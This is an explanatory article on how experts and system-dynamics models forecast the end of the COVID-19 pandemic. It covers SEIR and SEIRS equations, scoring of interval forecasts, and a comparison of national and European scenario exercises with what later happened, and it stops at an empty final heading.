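# Forecasting the end of the COVID-19 pandemic: how expert scenarios and system-dynamics models were built and tested

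## What it means to forecast the end of a pandemic

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, spread around the world in early 2020. From then until 2022, experts and modellers tried to predict how the pandemic would end. Some thought countries might eliminate the virus within their borders. Others expected it to become a permanent, mild infection, or to return in waves that societies would come to tolerate. The endgame is the transition from the emergency to whichever of these lasting states follows.

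Forecasting how a pandemic will end is harder than forecasting next week's deaths because the end depends on variants that do not exist yet, how long immunity lasts, and how many deaths people will accept before they change their behavior.

### The pandemic in outline

On 31 December 2019, the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) found a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". WHO (2020) declared a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest formal level of alarm, on 30 January 2020, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. By 11 March, more than 100 countries were reporting cases and WHO was calling the outbreak a pandemic (Medical Xpress, 2021). During the first waves, people had no vaccine and almost no immunity. Iran, Italy and Spain were among the countries with heavy early transmission.

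Britain began the first mass vaccination against COVID-19 in December 2020, according to ABS-CBN News. *Novel use of online optimization in a mathematical model of COVID-19* dates the start of the United States campaign to 14 December.

Meanwhile, new variants were quickly replacing old ones. WHO designated Delta, first documented in India in October 2020, a "variant of concern" on 11 May 2021 (WHO, 2021). It added Omicron on 26 November 2021, two days after South Africa reported it (WHO, *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron*, 2021). Howerton and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* that in the United States, Delta passed half of all infections on 23 June 2021 and Omicron did so on 21 December, less than four weeks after WHO named it.

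WHO (2026) estimates that excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from past trends, peaked at 10.4 million in 2021. It estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The difference includes both COVID-19 deaths not recorded as such and deaths from disrupted health care, so a model that reproduces the official count perfectly may still miss much of the pandemic's death toll.

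WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023. According to WHO (2023), its advisers had pointed to falling deaths and hospital admissions and to high immunity in the population, and the Director-General described COVID-19 as "an established and ongoing health issue". It was still one in 2026, when WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the global risk as moderate on 30 July and reported more than 779 million confirmed cases and over seven million confirmed deaths since the pandemic began. In the 28 days to 26 July 2026, WHO (2026) received reports of 34,248 new cases from 55 countries and 164 deaths from 33. These counts are far below the true numbers because many countries have stopped testing widely or reporting at all. ECDC's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern as of 28 August 2026* (2026), from the European Union's disease-control agency, listed no variant that met its criteria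 for concern, which is a better sign than the low counts that the pandemic has quietened.

### What could count as an end

Eradication means that infections fall to zero worldwide and stay there without further effort. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. Elimination means zero transmission within one country or region, which then has to keep stopping infections that arrive from elsewhere. New Zealand achieved this for long stretches of 2020 and 2021. MIT's Sloan School of Management (2022) listed it with China, South Korea, Australia and Japan as countries that controlled the disease very well for two years, until more contagious variants required stronger and more costly measures. Eradication is also difficult because SARS-CoV-2 has established itself in animals, as WHO noted in 2026, and could return from them even if no human carried it.

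An endemic disease stays in a population at a level, or in a seasonal pattern, that people can roughly predict. It can still be severe. *The Importance of Vaccination in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that endemicity implies foreseeable numbers of infections and deaths, but not necessarily lower numbers. Malaria, for example, is endemic in much of Africa and kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

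The end of the emergency in May 2023 was an official decision, distinct from any of these states. People don't necessarily stop wearing masks on the day an official makes that decision, or on the day the disease settles into a pattern. Anyone who forecasts "the end" has to say which of these events they mean, and many arguments about whether a forecast came true are about which event it predicted.

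### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with all uncertainties taken into account. On 20 July 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast that the country would probably report between 1,800 and 5,600 new COVID-19 deaths in the week ending 13 August. The range in CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022) came from an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models into one. CDC warned that even the ensemble had not reliably predicted rapid changes in trend, which limits its use for forecasting the end of a pandemic.

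A scenario is a stated set of assumptions about the future, not a prediction that they will come true. In *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths*, Borchering, Viboud and colleagues (2021) gave six modelling teams four scenarios for the United States from April to September 2021. The scenarios combined two levels of vaccination with two levels of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are voluntary or mandatory measures such as masks, distancing, closures and travel restrictions. In the high-vaccination scenarios, 50 million people a month received a first dose of the Moderna or Pfizer vaccine, and coverage could reach 90% of a group. In the low-vaccination scenarios, the figures were 45 million and 75%, and the vaccines were less effective. Adherence to NPIs fell in a straight line from its March level and was either 50% or 80% lower by September.

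A projection is a model's estimate of what would happen under a given scenario. Across the four scenarios, the combined models projected a peak of 7,000 to 11,100 weekly deaths in May. Borchering and colleagues said these numbers were meant to show the plausible range, not to forecast the most likely outcome. When they published in mid-May, they added that reported disease in April had been at the lower end of that range.

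The distinction matters when events differ from what the scenarios assumed. All four scenarios included the Alpha variant, but none included Delta, which became dominant midway through the projection period. Anyone who compares the projections with the deaths of that August is therefore testing the model and its assumptions together, and cannot tell from a large error which of the two was wrong.

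Howerton and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between the categories in practice. Several groups behind CDC's July 2022 forecast assumed that existing distancing measures would continue for four weeks, so their forecasts included a scenario assumption. Such an assumption may introduce little error over four weeks, but it can determine the result over a year.

### Stocks, flows and the SEIR model

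Many COVID-19 models extend a scheme that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. A common version, the SEIR model, divides a population of $N$ people into four stocks. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Susceptible people ($S$) can catch the virus. Exposed people ($E$) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people ($I$) can, and removed people have recovered or died. The usual letter for this last stock is R; $Z$ replaces it here, because $R$ also stands for the reproduction number. The equations give the change in each stock per day:

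$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N} - \sigma E,$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Only a share $S/N$ of the population is still susceptible, so there are $\beta SI/N$ new infections per day. People spend an average of $1/\sigma$ days in the exposed stock and $1/\gamma$ days in the infectious stock.

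The basic reproduction number $R_0$ is the average number of people one case infects when all are susceptible and behave normally. In this model it is the daily rate times the duration, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$ with $\beta$ at its normal value. Someone who infects 0.6 people a day for five days infects three. The effective reproduction number $R$ is the same average under current conditions:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S}{N},$$

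where $\beta$ now takes its current value, which masks or closures may have lowered. Adding the equations for $E$ and $I$ shows why $R = 1$ is the threshold:

$$\frac{d(E+I)}{dt} = \gamma I\,(R - 1).$$

The number of people carrying the virus grows when $R$ exceeds 1 and shrinks when $R$ is below 1. If behaviour stays normal and $R_0$ is 3, growth stops once two thirds of the population are immune, since $S/N$ is then one third. The number of carriers then falls from whatever level it has reached, and many more people catch the virus during the decline.

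Small differences in $R$ around the threshold have large effects. Ten rounds of transmission multiply infections about elevenfold at $R = 1.27$, while at 0.9 they cut them to about a third. *Modeling vaccination rollouts, SARS-CoV-2 variants and the requirement for non-pharmaceutical interventions* used these two values for Italy. With no vaccination, its model projected up to 298,000 deaths from April 2021 to January 2022 at the higher value and 30,000 at the lower. The paper labels both values $R_0$ even though they reflect measures in force. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* instead uses $R_t$ for a number that changes over time but leaves out immunity, and multiplies it by the susceptible share to get the effective number. Readers who compare values across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

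Two feedback loops drive the plain SEIR model. In the reinforcing loop, infectious people cause new infections, which add to the number of infectious people, so early growth is exponential. The balancing loop counteracts this growth because each infection leaves fewer susceptible people to infect. With a constant $\beta$ and permanent immunity, the model produces one wave that rises, falls and ends.

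COVID-19 behaved differently because immunity wanes, which returns people from $Z$ to $S$, and because $\beta$ changes. People protect themselves when deaths or the perceived risk are high and go back to normal life when the risk seems to fall. *Pharmaceutical and non-pharmaceutical interventions for controlling the COVID-19 pandemic* treats this pattern as essential to designing policy. It creates a second balancing loop, in which deaths rise, people cut their contacts, infections and then deaths fall, people relax, and the virus comes back.

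System dynamics is modelling with stocks, flows and feedback loops like these, in which outcomes alter their own causes. A quantity is endogenous if the model computes it from its own state, and exogenous if the modeller supplies it. In the American scenarios of 2021, adherence to NPIs was exogenous because it declined in a preset straight line regardless of how many people died.

A model that estimates deaths from infections needs the infection fatality rate (IFR), the share of all infections, detected or not, that end in death. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus, tests detect 250 of them, and five die. The IFR is 0.5%, while deaths divided by known cases give 2%. *The Importance of Vaccination in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the ratio of deaths to known cases fell worldwide from 3.33% in February 2021 to 0.38% a year later. Vaccines and a less lethal variant explain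 part of such a fall, but a change in the share of infections that tests detect would also change the ratio, so modelers cannot use it as the IFR.

### How to score a forecast that gives a range

Good forecasts state their uncertainty, usually as prediction intervals around a median. The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If a modeller issues 95% intervals for 100 places, about 95 outcomes should fall inside; if only 70 do, the modeller was overconfident. Coverage is informative only over many varied cases, because one unexpected variant can push outcomes outside the intervals for weeks in a row. High coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since very wide intervals can contain every outcome.

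The weighted interval score closes the loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for COVID-19 forecasts. Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% interval. Its interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u).$$

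The first term is the width, and the others penalise an outcome below or above the interval. For a forecast with median $m$ and $K$ intervals, the weighted interval score is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Lower is better, and the unit is that of the data, here deaths. Consider two invented forecasts of weekly deaths with the same median:

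| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% interval | 2,500 to 3,500 | 2,900 to 3,100 |
| 90% interval | 1,500 to 4,500 | 2,700 to 3,300 |
| Score if 3,050 people die | 170 | 42 |
| Score if 4,000 people die | 560 | 872 |

If 4,000 people die, the narrow forecast's median is off by 1,000, which is halved to 500. The 50% interval is 200 wide and misses by 900. Adding four times the miss to the width gives 3,800, and multiplying by the interval's weight of 0.25 gives 950. The 90% interval is 600 wide and misses by 700. Adding twenty times the miss to the width gives 14,600, and multiplying by the weight of 0.05 gives 730. The three parts sum to 2,180, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 872. Narrow intervals improve the score when they contain the outcome but add a large penalty when they miss it. Statisticians call the score proper because forecasters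 cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than what they believe.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts for the United States from teams there and abroad, and asked them for eleven prediction intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score based on such intervals the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same eleven levels and weights.

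Choosing the weighted interval score involves a judgement about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on about 60 and the other, somewhat narrower, on about 80, when the true need turns out to be 190. The weighted interval score gives the second forecast a better (lower) score, 87.8 against 103.9, because it came closer. The older logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, so it ranks the first higher, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second forecast would surely have been more useful to a hospital manager, though both would have left the wards badly short of beds.

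A forecast's score also means little by itself, because all forecasters make large errors in weeks with many deaths. Evaluators therefore compare it with a benchmark's score for the same weeks and places. The simplest benchmark is a constant model, which forecasts that future deaths will equal the latest observed level.

The main test case for these ideas is Hazhir Rahmandad and John Sterman's *Quantifying the COVID-19 endgame* (2022), a system-dynamics study of 93 countries. In its model, people and governments respond to the deaths they see. Its projections date from the first year of Omicron, long enough ago to compare them with what happened.

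## Drawing up scenarios for the end with experts

An SEIR model cannot run without values for how fast immunity wanes and how contagious the next variant will be. For most of 2020 and 2021, nobody could supply those values for the years ahead, so groups of experts described possible futures in words. In the full procedure, the organisers choose a question and a time horizon, pick the experts, identify the forces that are both important and uncertain, combine those forces into a few scenarios, and name the signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. Most of the COVID-19 exercises included few such signs, so they are hard to judge now.

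### The question and the horizon

In *The Future of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Moore, Lipsitch and colleagues (2020) asked how infections would rise and fall over the next two years, mainly in the temperate Northern Hemisphere. The four authors came from Harvard, Tulane and the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), which published the report on 30 April 2020, seven weeks after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

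They looked for a precedent. The coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had spread too differently to be of use, so they chose pandemic influenza, which also meets a population with little immunity, travels through the air and spreads from people without symptoms. Of eight influenza pandemics since the early 1700s, seven had an early peak that faded within months and a second substantial peak about six months after the first. From this record the authors drew three scenarios:

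- Repeated smaller waves follow the spring wave of 2020 and gradually diminish sometime in 2021.
- A larger wave comes in the autumn or winter of 2020, with one or more smaller ones in 2021, as in 1918–19.
- Transmission continues as a "slow burn" without clear waves, a pattern that no earlier influenza pandemic had shown.

They then adjusted for what was different about the new virus. Early estimates of $R_0$ from China were 2.0 to 2.5, compared with medians of 1.8 or less for the four influenza pandemics since 1900, so more people would have to become immune before the pandemic could stop. They estimated that 60% to 70% of the population would need to be immune and that the pandemic would probably last 18 to 24 months. They advised American health authorities to plan for the large autumn wave, which they regarded as the worst case, and to assume there would be no vaccine.

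In February 2021 the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations worldwide, set up a panel to map the next three to five years of the pandemic and identify the choices by governments and citizens that would lead to a better outcome for the whole world. The scenarios ranged from one in which new vaccines worked against every variant and all countries controlled the virus together, to one in which variants repeatedly escaped the vaccines, rich countries kept re-vaccinating their people, and other countries went through wave after wave of infection. Because the scenarios covered the whole world, vaccine sharing was one of the main things that could go well or badly, whereas a study of a single country can easily treat it as outside its scope.

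### Who the experts are and how they answer

A small group drafts scenarios quickly, but its members may all see the problem the same way. None of the three CIDRAP scenarios included a new variant, for instance, although the report warned that immunity might last only a few months.

The Delphi method is the standard way of consulting a larger group. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s and early 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, typically the median and the range of the middle half, sometimes with the reasons given for answers outside that range. The experts answer again, and can change their minds without embarrassment. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding the result, as can easily happen in a meeting.

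Written reasons take a long time to summarise between rounds, so for decades many Delphi studies gave participants little feedback except numbers. The Dynamic Argumentative Delphi automates this step. A respondent reads a statement about the future online, gives an estimate, such as the year by which it will come true, and supports it by ticking an argument already on the page or adding a new one. The software ranks the arguments by votes and shows the updated list to the next respondent. Hundreds of people can take part this way, but the list grows long, and a tired respondent may tick whatever is already popular.

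The European Commission chose this method for Technopolis Group's *The scientific, technological and societal conditions for the end of the COVID-19* (2021). In the summer of 2020, hundreds of experts from across Europe judged statements about how the continent might look in 2023, covering medicine, public health, the economy and society. The consultants separated the statements the experts agreed on from those they disagreed on, and built five scenarios around the disagreements. These ranged from a greener and fairer Europe to one with civil unrest. The middle scenario was a "new normal", with COVID-19 as a seasonal disease, sporadic outbreaks, and regional lockdowns when necessary.

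Iftekhar, Priesemann and colleagues (2021), in *A look into the future of the COVID-19 pandemic in Europe*, borrowed more loosely from Delphi. Four organisers, all supported by Germany's Max Planck Society, sent open-ended questions to scientists in many European countries and disciplines, then wrote up the common ground and some of the disagreements. The organisers and experts, 34 people in all, were co-authors of the paper. They described what Europe could expect in summer 2021, the following autumn and winter, and over three to five years. Open questions let experts raise matters the organisers had not thought of, but they produce no distribution of answers, so readers cannot tell how many experts held a given view. Iftekhar and colleagues state that not every author necessarily agreed with every sentence.

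Repeated rounds tend to produce agreement. In *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, 386 experts from 112 countries and territories considered 41 statements, and average agreement rose from 89% to 96% over three rounds. The panel was choosing actions to recommend, so its agreement is little evidence of anyone's ability to predict. Four chairs chose a core group of 40, who then suggested others, which may help explain why agreement was so high from the start. People who know each other's work and have read the same papers can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

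### Finding the forces that matter

A force is worth building scenarios around if it would greatly change the outcome and nobody knows how it will develop. The steep rise in the risk of death with age was important but well known by 2021, so it belonged in the background of every scenario.

The most explicit account of this step comes from the Netherlands. On 2 September 2021, the WRR (a scientific council that advises the government) and the KNAW (the national academy of sciences) published five scenarios in *Navigeren en anticiperen in onzekere tijden* ("Navigating and anticipating in uncertain times"). *Coronavirus disease 2019 scenarios for a long-term strategy under fundamental uncertainty* (Brom, de Hoog and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scenarios were developed. The two bodies started from a *Nature* survey of about a hundred immunologists, virologists and infectious-disease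 researchers, and settled on four driving forces: immunity, vaccination, mutations of the virus, and human behaviour. They then used interviews with policymakers and with scientists from many other fields to extend the scenarios to schools, work, human rights and other parts of society.

Other groups arrived at much the same list. Iftekhar and colleagues named population immunity and vaccination, variants of concern, and the public's response to policy. Technopolis Group saw the population's immunity as the key uncertainty, which public decisions and civic engagement would affect. All of these factors enter an SEIR model through either waning immunity or changes in $\beta$.

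The forces also affect each other. The UK Government's *Covid-19 Medium-Term Scenarios*, a two-page note from February 2022, describes a feedback loop in which more infections give the virus more chances to evolve, and new variants cause more infections.

### From forces to a few futures

Four forces with two possible states each give 16 combinations. ECDC's *Long-term qualitative scenarios and considerations of their implications for preparedness and response* (2022) lists 13 variables, which would give 8,192 combinations with two states each. Even 16 scenarios are too many for a minister to read, so the authors choose a few that are internally consistent and would require different policies. This choice depends more on the authors' judgement than any other part of the work.

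The Dutch bodies kept five:

- **Return to normal.** Enough people worldwide become immune, the virus does not escape that immunity, and COVID-19 disappears completely.
- **Flu+.** The disease becomes endemic, with annual waves. Most people do not fall seriously ill, but vulnerable groups remain at risk, and boosters and temporary measures may still be necessary.
- **External threat.** Affluent countries control the virus while it circulates and mutates elsewhere, so they keep strict borders.
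- **Continuous struggle.** New variants keep appearing, some of them resistant to the vaccines, and hospitals have to choose between COVID-19 patients and others.
- **Worst case.** Immunity and vaccines give only limited protection, deaths keep mounting, and governments concentrate on core tasks.

This list leaves a large gap between the complete disappearance of the virus and a disease somewhat worse than influenza, with no scenario in which the virus stayed and became mild. By February 2022, after Omicron, Brom and colleagues judged a return to normal highly unlikely. When the Dutch advisory bodies worked through the scenarios again that November, WRR's *A future-proof Covid policy calls for action based on different scenarios* (2022) listed "Common cold" in its place.

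The five scenarios in ECDC's August 2022 report cover the European Union and European Economic Area over the decade to 2032. An in-house team wrote them and presented them to the agency's advisory forum. In "A diminished threat", reinfections are fairly common but rarely put anyone in hospital. "Regular reinfections" adds variants that evade immunity, yearly vaccines for people at risk, falling uptake of those vaccines, and little public tolerance for restrictions. In two other scenarios, hospitals can barely manage the winters, or cannot manage them. The last is a new pandemic, which could come from a new coronavirus variant or a different virus.

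The British note has four scenarios: "reasonable best-case", "central optimistic", "central pessimistic" and "reasonable worst-case". In all of them the virus continues to circulate, infections come in waves, and a fairly stable pattern takes two to ten years to emerge. The scenarios differ mainly in how easily new variants spread, how well they escape immunity, and how severe they are. The note distinguishes a variant's intrinsic severity from its realised severity, which is the harm it does in a population that already has some immunity. A variant with the same intrinsic severity as Delta could therefore cause far fewer deaths than Delta did.

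Ordering scenarios from good to bad makes them easy to remember, but it also makes everything worsen together. In the British "central optimistic" scenario, people take many voluntary precautions during waves. In the "central pessimistic" one they take few, and in the worst case, where the disease is most severe, they take almost none or fight over them. This is possible, but in 2020 people often cut their contacts as deaths rose. Iftekhar and colleagues expected acceptance of restrictions to recover once illness and death reached levels that a society found intolerable. If they were right, the combination in the British worst case would tend not to last, because many deaths would bring the precautions back. Written scenarios have no mechanism to enforce this kind of consistency, so the people writing them have to check for it themselves.

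The exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Who produced the scenarios | Horizon | Matter covered | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 2020 | Four authors | About two years | Waves of infection | No probabilities; a worst case to plan for |
| Technopolis Group, 2021 | Consultants, after a Delphi survey of hundreds | 2023 | Medicine, economy, society | A staff vote on the likeliest |
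| Iftekhar and colleagues, 2021 | 34 authors, by questionnaire | A few months to five years | Virus, policy, some society | Words such as "unlikely" |
| WRR and KNAW, 2021 | Two advisory bodies, with interviews | 2026 | Virus and society | None |
| UK Government, 2022 | No named panel | 12–18 months, then 2–10 years | Mostly the virus | Labels such as "central" |
| ECDC, 2022 | In-house team | 2032 | Virus, medicine, society | Explicitly refused |

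Including society makes scenarios less precise, since it is hard to measure whether a country has lost social cohesion. But it made the Dutch scenarios useful to people outside medicine. Ministries, mayors, local health authorities and sports associations held sessions on what each scenario would mean for them, and the head of Dutch infection control used the scenarios to brief parliament.

### Signs of which future is unfolding

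A useful sign needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source of data. An invented example is "Hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the Netherlands stay below 200 a week throughout January 2024." Planners could then agree in advance what to do if admissions cross that threshold. Moore and colleagues urged officials to set such triggers for bringing restrictions back, but left the choice of values to them.

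The British note came closest to providing signs of which scenario was unfolding, because each of its scenarios includes an expectation for the next 12 to 18 months. The best case has a relatively small resurgence in the autumn and winter of 2022–23, with little severe disease. The central optimistic scenario has a seasonal wave about as large and severe as the Omicron wave then under way. In the central pessimistic scenario, a new variant of concern causes a large wave, possibly outside autumn and winter. In the worst case, a very large wave brings more severe disease across much of the population. "Relatively small" and "large" are imprecise, however. The UK Government also warned that events over those months might not reveal which long-term pattern would follow, so even a clear match with one scenario would have been weak evidence about the long term.

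### Whether to attach probabilities

ECDC declined to give its scenarios probabilities or to call any of them more likely than another. One good reason to avoid probabilities is that there is no record for estimating how often a coronavirus in its third year among humans produces a dangerous new variant. A number can also give false confidence, and officials who read "60%" beside one scenario may stop preparing for the others. Brom and colleagues compare drawing up scenarios to chess, where a player can't predict the opponent's moves but can anticipate them, including unlikely and dangerous ones.

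The chess comparison also supports the other side, because good players weigh likelihood all the time. They concentrate on the likely replies and the most damaging ones instead of giving every legal move equal attention.

Governments also have to judge how likely a scenario is when they decide what to spend. Suppose that reserve hospital capacity costs €100 million a year and would prevent €1 billion of harm in a year with an unmanageable winter. On those figures alone, the capacity is worth buying if the chance of such a winter is above 10%. An official who decides whether to buy it is implicitly judging whether the chance is that high. If the experts don't estimate the probability, the official has to guess it with less knowledge.

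Labels such as "central" and "reasonable worst-case" hint at likelihood, but two readers may infer quite different probabilities from them. In March 2021, more than 100 policy researchers at Technopolis Group voted on which of the five scenarios was most likely, and the "new normal" won. The result doesn't show how likely the voters thought it was, because someone who gave it a 30% chance and someone who gave it a 90% chance could both have voted for it.

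A stronger, more technical objection to assigning probabilities is that they should add up to 100% only if the scenarios exclude each other and cover every possible outcome. ECDC's scenarios can follow one another within the same decade, and the UK Government allowed that events might fall outside all four of its own. Detailed scenarios are also less likely than they feel, because all their assumptions have to hold together. "A diminished threat" rests on six listed assumptions, including long-lasting protection against severe disease and effective antiviral drugs. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all six would hold only 26% of the time. Technopolis Group thought it highly likely that none of its own five scenarios would quite match 2023.

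The sensible compromise is probably to assign probabilities to a few dated, measurable events that distinguish between the scenarios, and to leave the scenarios themselves without numbers. None of these exercises did this, though other forecasters gave numerical probabilities that evaluators could later score.

### Which scenarios came closest

By mid-2026 COVID-19 was a permanent disease that killed far fewer people than in 2021. Descendants of Omicron had kept evading immunity to infection, as the JN.1 variant did in the winter of 2023–24, while protection against severe disease largely held. Most governments had dropped general restrictions and offered boosters mainly to people at higher risk. "Regular reinfections" describes this well, including the fall in vaccine uptake. But it dates from August 2022, when Omicron had been dominant for months and much of the pattern was already visible.

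The Dutch scenarios are a better test, because they date from before Omicron and their charts run from 2020 to 2026. "Flu+" came closest, although the waves did not keep to the influenza season. In the United States, for example, infections rose in the summers of 2023 and 2024 as well as in the winters. For some months after Omicron appeared, "Continuous struggle" would have seemed the better description. It is hard to judge how far off the curves were, because the charts were only illustrations. Their vertical axis originally stood for deaths, and Brom and colleagues later allowed it to stand for severe illness more broadly.

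In the "new normal" scenario for 2023, the virus was still around, but vaccination had largely stopped community transmission and governments imposed regional lockdowns when needed. The virus did remain, but community transmission continued and the lockdowns ended.

In a bolder statement in early 2021, the International Science Council said it expected countries that had controlled the virus and countries with heavy transmission to eventually end up in a similar situation, since none could stay isolated for ever. New Zealand gave up elimination in late 2021 and China did so a year later. Iftekhar and colleagues were more hopeful and suggested that some countries that had achieved elimination might vaccinate enough people to prevent local transmission permanently. All five of their examples (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Vietnam) later had large waves.

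Iftekhar and colleagues also wrote that countries with high vaccine uptake could, "at worst", expect modest waves in the winter of 2021–22 if they kept moderate measures in place. Denmark and Portugal, among the most vaccinated countries in Europe, reported record case numbers that January. However, two sentences after that forecast, the paper warned that new variants might upset a successful strategy, and Omicron was a new variant. The warning was reasonable, but it made the forecast compatible with almost any winter.

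Moore and colleagues made the earliest and riskiest predictions. They expected a vaccine in 2021 at the earliest, but Britain began mass vaccination in December 2020. Their worst case correctly predicted the winter wave of 2020–21, which was far deadlier than the spring wave in the United States. But it was too optimistic about 2021, predicting smaller waves in the year when worldwide excess deaths peaked. The 60% to 70% immunity threshold also proved wrong. ECDC noted in 2022 that many European countries had reached or were approaching high immunity against severe disease, yet the virus kept spreading because that immunity did much less to prevent infection.

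Their estimate of 18 to 24 months is harder to judge. Counted from the report's date, that period ended between the end of October 2021 and the end of April 2022. In April 2022 the European Commission proposed moving from emergency management to a more sustainable approach, which would make the estimate about right for Europe. WHO kept its emergency declaration in force for another year, so by that measure the estimate was at least a year too short.

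The British scenarios covered so many possibilities that one of them was almost bound to look right, though any one of them could still be wrong. WHO named no new variant of concern in the following 18 months, which counts against the central pessimistic scenario, and no wave brought the broad rise in severe disease expected in the worst case. But infections in Britain peaked in late March 2022 and again in July, both times with Omicron sublineages. These large waves outside autumn and winter fitted the pessimistic scenario, while the low level of severe disease fitted the best case.

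## Modelling immunity over several years

Several of the expert scenarios went wrong because the virus kept infecting people who already had immunity from infection or vaccination. The plain SEIR model also leaves out reinfection, since its recovered people never become susceptible again. Adding a flow from recovered back to susceptible makes the modelled infection persist instead of ending after a single wave. The number of infections and deaths each year then depends mostly on how long immunity lasts and what it protects against.

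### From one wave to a steady infection rate

Suppose that immune people lose their protection at a rate $\omega$, so that immunity lasts $D = 1/\omega$ on average. Two of the four SEIR equations change:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{S I}{N} + \omega Z, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma I - \omega Z.$$

Modellers call this the SEIRS model, where the final S stands for the return to the susceptible stock. The first wave looks much as before. Afterwards, waning immunity slowly refills the susceptible stock, and infections rise again once $R$ exceeds 1. If $\beta$ stays constant, each later wave is smaller than the last, until new infections exactly replace the immunity people lose. This steady state is the simplest mathematical description of an endemic disease.

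In the steady state, infections neither grow nor shrink, so $R = 1$. Since $R = R_0 \cdot S/N$ when people behave normally, the susceptible share $S/N$ must be $1/R_0$. Everyone else, a share of $1 - 1/R_0$, is either infected or immune.

The size of a constant stock equals its inflow times the average time spent in it. A hospital that admits ten patients a day for five days each has 50 patients. Here people enter the "infected or immune" group by catching the virus, and stay for the duration of infection $L$ plus the duration of immunity $D$, both in years. If $i$ is the number of infections per person per year, then

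$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0} = i\,(L + D), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = \frac{1 - 1/R_0}{L + D}.$$

With an illustrative $R_0$ of 5, ten days of infection and one year of immunity, the formula gives 0.8 divided by 1.027, or about 0.78 infections per person per year, so the average person catches the virus every 15 months. In a population of 330 million, roughly that of the United States, there are 257 million infections a year. With an IFR of 0.05%, about 128,000 people die a year.

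The table varies two of the inputs and keeps the others the same. All the values are illustrative.

| Duration of immunity | Infections per person per year | Deaths a year, IFR 0.01% | Deaths a year, IFR 0.05% | Deaths a year, IFR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.52 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 year | 0.78 | 26,000 | 128,000 | 257,000 |
| 2 years | 0.39 | 13,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 |
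| 5 years | 0.16 | 5,000 | 26,000 | 53,000 |

Deaths are proportional to the IFR and almost inversely proportional to the duration of immunity. A more contagious virus makes much less difference. Doubling $R_0$ from 5 to 10 raises the infection rate only from 0.78 to 0.88, because the share of people who are infected or immune rises only from 80% to 90%.

The formula leaves out births, vaccination, seasons and differences between people. It also gives a long-run average, so a hospital cannot use it to predict when the next wave will come.

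### Protection against infection, disease and transmission

Different parts of immunity fade at different rates, but the formula treats people as completely immune until the day they become completely susceptible. Lavine, Bjornstad and Antia (2021), in *Immunological characteristics govern the transition of COVID-19 to endemicity*, used separate waning rates for protection against catching the virus, protection against illness in those who still catch it, and the reduction in how much they infect others.

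There are good biological reasons to model protection against infection separately from protection against severe disease. Antibodies that are already present can stop the virus before it multiplies, but their levels fall quickly. *Perspective Overview of Changing Population Immunity to COVID-19* reports a marked decline within 100 days of infection. Memory B and T cells last longer. They often respond too slowly to prevent an infection, but fast enough to keep it from becoming severe. People who clear the virus sooner also have fewer days in which to pass it on. In an older experiment that Lavine and colleagues cite, volunteers could catch the same common-cold coronavirus again within a year, but they had milder symptoms and shorter infections.

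Each protection changes a different part of the calculation. The duration of protection against infection is $D$. Protection against severe disease lowers the IFR, so a country can have many infections but few deaths. Protection against transmission in effect lowers $R_0$, because nearly all infections in the steady state are reinfections. If reinfected people are half as infectious as those infected for the first time, an $R_0$ of 5 is effectively 2.5. The infection rate then falls from 0.78 to 0.58, which cuts deaths by a quarter. Halving the IFR halves them.

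### How long immunity lasts

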